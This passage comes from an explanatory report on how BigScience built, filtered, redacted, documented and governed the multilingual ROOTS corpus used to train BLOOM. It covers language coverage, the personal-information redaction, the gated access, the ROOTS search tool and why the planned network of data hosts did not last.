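For the text "ok_ok_good_ok" and $n = 3$, there are nine different sequences, so $k = \sqrt{9} = 3$. The three largest counts are 2, 2 and 1, and all the counts add up to 11, so the score is 5/11. Using only the largest count would tend to give short documents too high a score, and using every sequence that occurred at least twice would tend to do the same for long documents. The team found that the square root worked well for both.

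Fluent speakers then set the maximum score allowed for each language, because a limit that suits English may be wrong for a language with different grammar or spelling. They used a tool that showed which documents a given limit would remove. The team took text from OSCAR only for the 13 languages that had speakers who could do this.

The speakers also reviewed the word lists used to filter out pornography. Le Scao and colleagues point to an earlier corpus whose list had also suppressed text by LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience told the speakers to keep a word on the list only if it is always sexual, and to take off insults, medical terms and any word for a race or sexual orientation. The filter removed about 1 percent of documents in each language. It was deliberately cautious, and the English OSCAR text still contained more of the listed words than the catalogue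 sources did.

Together, the filters removed 5.2 percent of documents in Basque, 17.2 percent in English and 48.8 percent in Bengali. This variation probably reflects both the quality of the original text and the choices of the people who set the limits. The contribution list names only one person who helped set them for Basque, Itziar Gonzalez-Dios, and one for Bengali, Manan Dey. A second Bengali speaker might have chosen limits that kept many more documents.

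The team also removed duplicates from OSCAR, partly because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. It compared short documents in full and searched longer ones for shared passages. On average, about 22 percent of the data was duplicated.

### Which personal information the team removed

BigScience redacted personal information only in the OSCAR part of ROOTS, which it considered the greatest privacy risk. It searched the text using regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a particular form, such as an @ sign between two strings of characters. Placeholders replaced email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses, and identifying numbers such as phone and credit card numbers.

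Participants disagreed over which patterns to include. Patterns for numbers also match harmless text, and a model trained on too few numbers and dates may not learn how people write them. In their June 2022 blog post, Jernite and colleagues describe "lively conversation" among members of several working groups. The discussion tested the workshop's commitment to consensus before members settled on a final set of patterns. Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell led this last stage.

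A more ambitious plan for dealing with personal information failed. BigScience, the company Ontocord and a community called AISC ran a two-month hackathon in which 55 people created or labelled examples of personal information in nine languages, including Yoruba, Farsi and Hindi. Huu Nguyen led related work on *Muliwai*, a software library that uses language models to find names and other details that have no fixed form. It can also translate a sentence into another language, look for names there and compare the results. The team didn't use Muliwai on ROOTS because there was too much text, too little time and no full assessment of how changing the text would affect training.

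The final method therefore left ordinary names in place. It also didn't cover the chosen sources, even though volunteers had reported personal information in more than half of the December catalogue entries. It wouldn't have protected the woman in the invented Breton example, both because her name isn't a number or an email address and because the newspaper archive would have been a chosen source. The form included questions about personal information to help remove it later, so this is probably the clearest case of the workshop collecting careful documentation and then not acting on it.

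### How representative was the result?

The workshop first chose eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and looked for fluent speakers. On the advice of language communities, it then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo languages, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic ones. Any three or more fluent participants could add another language if they promised to select sources and guide the processing. This rule was meant to prevent a common failure of multilingual datasets, in which software mislabels text and nobody involved can read it. But it made coverage depend on who volunteered, and Russian, German and Japanese are missing.

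The table compares the number of entries in the December catalogue with the amount of text in ROOTS. The figures come from McMillan-Major and colleagues and Laurençon and colleagues. An entry can cover several languages. The Indic group includes southern Indian languages such as Tamil.

| Language group | Catalogue entries | Text in ROOTS (GB) | Share of ROOTS (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60 | 485.0 | 30.0 |
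| Chinese | 20 | 261.8 | 16.2 |
| French | 28 | 208.2 | 12.9 |
| Spanish | 36 | 175.1 | 10.8 |
| Programming languages | 1 | 174.7 | 10.8 |
| Portuguese | 19 | 79.3 | 4.9 |
| Arabic | 25 | 74.9 | 4.6 |
| Indic | 26 | 71.3 | 4.4 |
| Vietnamese | 29 | 43.7 | 2.7 |
| Indonesian | 28 | 20.0 | 1.2 |
| Catalan | 21 | 17.8 | 1.1 |
| Basque | 23 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Niger-Congo | 29 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

English makes up a much smaller share of the training text than it did for most earlier large models. The African languages had as many catalogue entries as Vietnamese but about a hundredth of the text. Thirteen of their 29 entries were organisations, which might help someone find text later but didn't supply any directly.

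These 22 languages, nearly half of the 46 natural languages in ROOTS, share 0.4 gigabytes of text. Swahili takes up more than half of that. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, has 170 kilobytes, about as much as a short book, and its only listed source is Wikipedia. A model can't learn much of a language from that little text, so the advertised count of 46 languages, though accurate, is a poor guide to what BLOOM could learn.

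More volunteers could have found more sources, but only ones that already existed in digital form. Laurençon and colleagues concede that relying on medium and large digital sources favours privileged speakers and varieties, both within and between languages.

### What the documentation covers

Each document in ROOTS consists of its text and a separate field with enough information to trace the document to its original source. The team kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so it could handle each one differently. Readers can look up descriptions of the datasets and explore the corpus by language online. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes software for searching the text itself. The sources range from 13th-century Arabic texts to French and Spanish newspapers from January 2022.

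The team also used a statistical check to find mistakes. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, needs more tokens for text unlike the material it was built from, so the team looked more closely at datasets with an unusually high number of tokens per byte. They found text labelled with the wrong language and errors in web crawling. Other outliers, such as song lyrics in Arabic, were not mistakes, and the team kept most of them.

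This level of documentation works well for a named newspaper or an existing dataset. For OSCAR, it identifies the web archive and the filters but contains no useful information about the millions of people who wrote the pages. Anyone who wanted to know whether ROOTS included their writing would have to search the text.

The code came from a public copy of GitHub projects, in the same programming languages that AlphaCode's developers had chosen for that earlier code-writing model. The team removed exact copies, very short and very long files, and files with too few or too many letters. Near-duplicates still made up almost a third of what remained.

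A bug in this process also removed everything that wasn't under a GPL licence. The GPL lets people reuse code but requires those who distribute modified versions to do so on the same terms. The bug therefore excluded projects under licences such as MIT and Apache, which many developers prefer because they impose fewer conditions. Laurençon and colleagues disclose the error in one sentence and don't estimate how much code it removed.

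## How much of the governance plan was carried out, and who followed it?

BigScience carried out the parts of its governance plan that one organised group could manage alone, such as describing the sources and restricting access to the text. The wider structure of hosts and agreements, meant to manage the text in the long run, did not outlast the workshop. *The ROOTS Search Tool*, which Jernite and seven colleagues published in February 2023, calls the result a "partial implementation" and says the governance structure "operated only for [the workshop's] duration".

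Akiki and colleagues criticise developers who "train first, ask questions later" and treat ethics and governance as damage control. They hoped BigScience would give later projects "a blueprint, or at least an inspiration". A blueprint is harder to provide than an inspiration, because other people need a working system to copy.

### What happened to the hosts

During the workshop, BigScience planned a small network in which each host would serve a different part of the training data for at least a year. It named the Allen Institute for AI (an American research institute), Huma-Num (a French service for humanities research) and national libraries as examples of suitable hosts. Its examples of data providers included the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. The organisers were also contacting potential partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. The organisations named in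 the plan had not necessarily agreed to take part.

A one-year commitment is short for a system that has to handle removal requests, since people may keep using a dataset for much longer.

On 20 June 2022, about three weeks after the closing workshop, Jernite and colleagues wrote that they were still "in the process of building up the proposed organization" that would keep ROOTS accessible. Eight months later, *The ROOTS Search Tool* referred in the past tense to the governance structure, which included the DSO, its central coordinating body. In 2024, McMillan-Major, De Toni and colleagues, again with Jernite as last author, also treated the structure as a proposal in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Language Data Sources*, a later version of the catalogue paper. They wrote that the catalogue would need something like the 2022 design before anyone could properly remove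 entries that misstate their licences.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* lists "explicit agreements with data custodians" among the parts of the plan that BigScience carried out, and suggests that a future project could rely on the same hosts and agreements. It doesn't name the custodians or give a number. They may have signed the draft contract, or they may only have given the workshop permission to use their text.

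Hugging Face ended up hosting ROOTS. According to Laurençon and colleagues, contributors gathered the sources in a dedicated section of the company's dataset hub so that the team could control access, and the team later released the corpus through the same hub. This was convenient, but it left the text in one of the public repositories that the governance group had criticised, rather than with hosts close to the providers.

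The catalogue gives an idea of how large a network the plan needed. McMillan-Major and colleagues report where the custodian was based for 164 of the 192 entries from December 2021. These custodians were spread over more than 35 countries and territories, most often Spain (27) and the United States (22). The five countries where BigScience had been looking for partners account for 48 of the 164, or 29 percent, and Kenya for just one. The organisers chose those countries before they had the catalogue, so the mismatch doesn't show carelessness. Giving every custodian a host in its own country would have required dozens of hosts. A single host for a region such as East Africa would have been easier to set up, but it would have had to work under several legal systems.

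### Who can get the text

In late 2022, Laurençon and colleagues announced a "preliminary gated" release of a large part of ROOTS to anyone who committed to the workshop's ethical charter. They were still working on a full release strategy that would account for each source's licence and governance needs. A few months later, researchers who wanted the whole corpus could apply to join BigScience's data organisation on the Hugging Face site.

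The preliminary arrangement was still in place about two years later. On a November 2024 copy of BigScience's *ROOTS Subset*, the page for a collection of United Nations documents, visitors have to log in, agree to share their contact details and accept the charter. A January 2025 copy of another subset's page from BigScience has the same conditions. They are much lighter than the ones in the governance plan:

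| Subject | Planned contract between host and modeler | Public notice on the ROOTS subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Host knows who has a copy | User logs in and shares contact details |
| Purpose | Contract sets out permitted uses | Not mentioned |
| Passing on copies | Banned | Not mentioned |
| Replacing old copies | At fixed intervals, if required | Not mentioned |
| Values | Optional "value alignment" check | User accepts the ethical charter |

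The notice omits the ban on sharing and the duty to fetch a fresh copy, the two rules that were supposed to make removal effective. Licences for individual sources may add further conditions. Hugging Face could use the contact details to tell users about a deletion, but a user who ignored the message would not break any rule in the notice.

The charter isn't a good substitute for a contract, because it describes how a research community wants to behave. Under inclusivity, for example, BigScience promises "equal access to the BigScience artifacts without any form of discrimination". It is hard to say exactly what that requires of someone with a copy of the United Nations documents.

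One advantage of the light conditions is that critics can probably access the subsets as easily as anyone else, because the notice on the subsets doesn't mention any review of a researcher's purpose. The original design left that review to the host. But access to the full corpus depended on an application, at least in 2023.

Documentation was one of the plan's more successful parts, but it was uneven. The page for the United Nations documents gives their share of ROOTS (2.8 percent) and of its Arabic text (10.7 percent), but the sections for the description, homepage, licence and speakers' locations are empty. This is one page out of several hundred, but its source is well known and should have been easy to describe.

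The stored corpus also protects privacy less than the account of BLOOM's training suggests. The team redacted the OSCAR text before training, but according to *The ROOTS Search Tool*, the dataset itself still contains unredacted text. People with access can therefore read details that the team hid from the model. But keeping the original text lets people apply better redaction software later, as the search tool's developers did for the results they display.

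### Searching the corpus

The search tool is the most useful piece of the governance work to appear after the workshop. It lets anyone search ROOTS, even if they can't download it. The closest tool at the time was a search page for C4, a large collection of web text, but there was no documentation of exactly what the page covered. Aleksandra Piktus was the first author of the paper on the ROOTS search tool, and Jernite was one of the other seven.

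The tool has two kinds of search. For approximate search, the developers cut every document into snippets of at most 128 words, about 2.2 billion in all, and built 13 indexes, mostly one per language or language group. The tool ranks the snippets with BM25, a standard formula that gives a snippet a higher score when the query's rarer words appear in it often. Short snippets make this ranking fairer because some documents in ROOTS exceed 280,000 words.

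For exact searches, the tool uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the computer can find them quickly. The approximate-search indexes alone take up 2.5 terabytes, more than ROOTS itself, and Hugging Face provides the machines.

Users see only short extracts, with email addresses and similar details visibly blanked out. The developers consider it impractical to reconstruct the corpus from these extracts, and at 1.6 terabytes they are surely right. But a patient user could probably recover a single article by searching for the last words of each extract to find the next, which might bother a newspaper that charges for its archive.

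A researcher soon used the tool to show that BLOOM shouldn't be evaluated on XNLI, a popular multilingual test, because the test overlaps with the training data. The tool's developers found text in Danish and Ukrainian, which are not among the corpus's 46 listed languages. They also found at least five extracts from OSCAR containing the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. When they searched for "Two Muslims", many of the OSCAR passages mentioned violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia and the chosen websites were more varied.

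These results support the group's earlier claim that researchers can examine training data without a public download. They are stronger evidence than summaries written by a host, because outsiders choose their own questions. But the tool allows only spot checks, so someone who wanted to measure how often the whole corpus links Muslims with violence would still need the text.

It can also help show what a model has memorised. BLOOM correctly completed Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech but not a less famous passage from *Macbeth*. The developers found at least 47 sources for the Hamlet speech in ROOTS and at least seven for the *Macbeth* passage. A model is expected to memorise text better when it appears in more sources, but two quotations are weak evidence of this.

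### What the tool does for a removal request

Suppose the newspaper archive from the invented Breton example had gone into ROOTS. The woman named in the 1998 article could search for her name in quotation marks. If she got the capital letters and punctuation right, she would find the passage, because the search tool doesn't hide ordinary names. She could then flag it and explain why it infringed her privacy.

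The procedure ends there, although under the plan the woman would have had a nearby host with a duty to respond. *The ROOTS Search Tool* describes the flags mainly as a basis for future research on collaborative data governance. A later project could use them to honour removal requests if it relied on the same hosts and agreements. The paper doesn't report how many flags users submitted or whether anyone deleted a text as a result.

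People who wrote web pages would have more trouble finding their text. The search tool's developers found that the source information attached to each document was inconsistent, and that only the pseudo-crawled websites, a small part of ROOTS, had web addresses. The OSCAR text, where the lack of consent is most serious, has no web addresses, so people can find their own writing there only by guessing a phrase that the filters didn't remove.

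### Why the plan stalled

Akiki and colleagues trace many of the workshop's difficulties to its legal form. The organisers repeatedly discussed setting up a separate legal entity that could raise money and hire people, but decided against it, largely because it would have taken too long. Staying informal also made it easier for industry employees to join, since they didn't need the formal approval that an established consortium would have required. But it put off companies whose legal departments had a strong say in what employees did, and it left the workshop unable to pay contributors or cover costs other than computing, such as licence fees.

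This choice suited a one-year project to train a model much better than it suited the DSO, whose contracts, licence rules and software would have needed upkeep for years. Volunteers joined for reasons such as visibility, training, co-authorship and the chance of a job. Those are good reasons to help finish a model or a paper, but they give people little reason to spend the following years handling removal requests.

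The lack of money also affected what BigScience could offer the owners of the text. In the preamble to its draft agreement, BigScience describes providers as institutions willing to license their data for research "on a royalty free basis". This fits poorly with "just rewards", one of the eight values on the governance group's list. In their earlier plan, the organisers suggested that providers could benefit in another way, by using the workshop's processing tools to index their own collections or train their own models. A national library might find that valuable, but a small newspaper without programmers probably wouldn't.

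A similar objection applies to the volunteers, who worked mostly unpaid on a corpus that a company now hosts. The organisers answer that volunteers could also pursue their own research, so both sides would benefit, and Hugging Face contributed paid staff as well. These are reasonable replies about fairness, but the corpus still depends on one company, which the distributed design was meant to prevent.

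The supercomputer deadline caused other problems, because groups working in parallel had little chance to use each other's results. For example, about a third of the catalogue's entries didn't make clear whether the source contained personal information. McMillan-Major and colleagues therefore removed the question from the form and decided that those preparing the text should assume every source did. Despite this cautious rule, the team then ran its redaction software only on OSCAR. The later paper recommends scanning sources automatically as people add them to a catalogue, to detect personal information while there is still time to leave a source out.

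The deadline explains the gaps in the corpus better than it explains the missing hosts. By June 2022 BLOOM was almost finished and the corpus had long been ready, yet the group was still trying to build the host organisation. The shortage of money and permanent staff is a more likely reason it didn't last.

BLOOM could be built without the governance structure, which probably also mattered. Akiki and colleagues estimate that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model with some of the modelling groups, the engineers and a filtered copy of OSCAR. They reject this option because it would have abandoned the project's aims of responsibility and inclusion. Still, the training run could go ahead without a host but not without a corpus, so work on the corpus was more urgent. Akiki and colleagues recommend that future projects hire programme managers early and work out in advance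 which tasks depend on which.

### Later projects

BigScience led to at least 16 papers and a European Commission-funded consortium on models that combine speech and text. Akiki and colleagues also name two follow-up projects, BigCode and BigLAM.

BigCode, a project about computer code, lists both Jernite and Thomas Wolf as members of its data organisation on Hugging Face. This overlap in people is weaker evidence that BigCode followed the BigScience plan than a shared set of rules would be.

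BigScience's *BigLAM* describes its project as a joint initiative with Hugging Face for libraries, archives and museums. This resembles the original governance plan, in which a national library could provide data, host it, or both. It also fits the advice of McMillan-Major and colleagues to work more closely with such institutions, which, unlike BigScience, expect to exist in 20 years.

The catalogue's creators left it open so that other projects could search it and add to it. In the 2024 paper, it still had 252 entries, the same number the ROOTS team had started from, so it had apparently stopped growing once the hackathons and work on the corpus ended.

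McMillan-Major and colleagues acknowledge that the system for checking catalogue entries was underdeveloped. They also acknowledge that the catalogue displays datasets that break the licence terms of their original sources, so it may help people find text they have no right to use. They suggest hiding such an entry from everyone except its submitter until the problem is fixed. They also propose having different people submit and review entries, and having students fill in and check entries as part of their courses. Classes would provide new contributors every year, which might suit a catalogue better than a few hackathons did.
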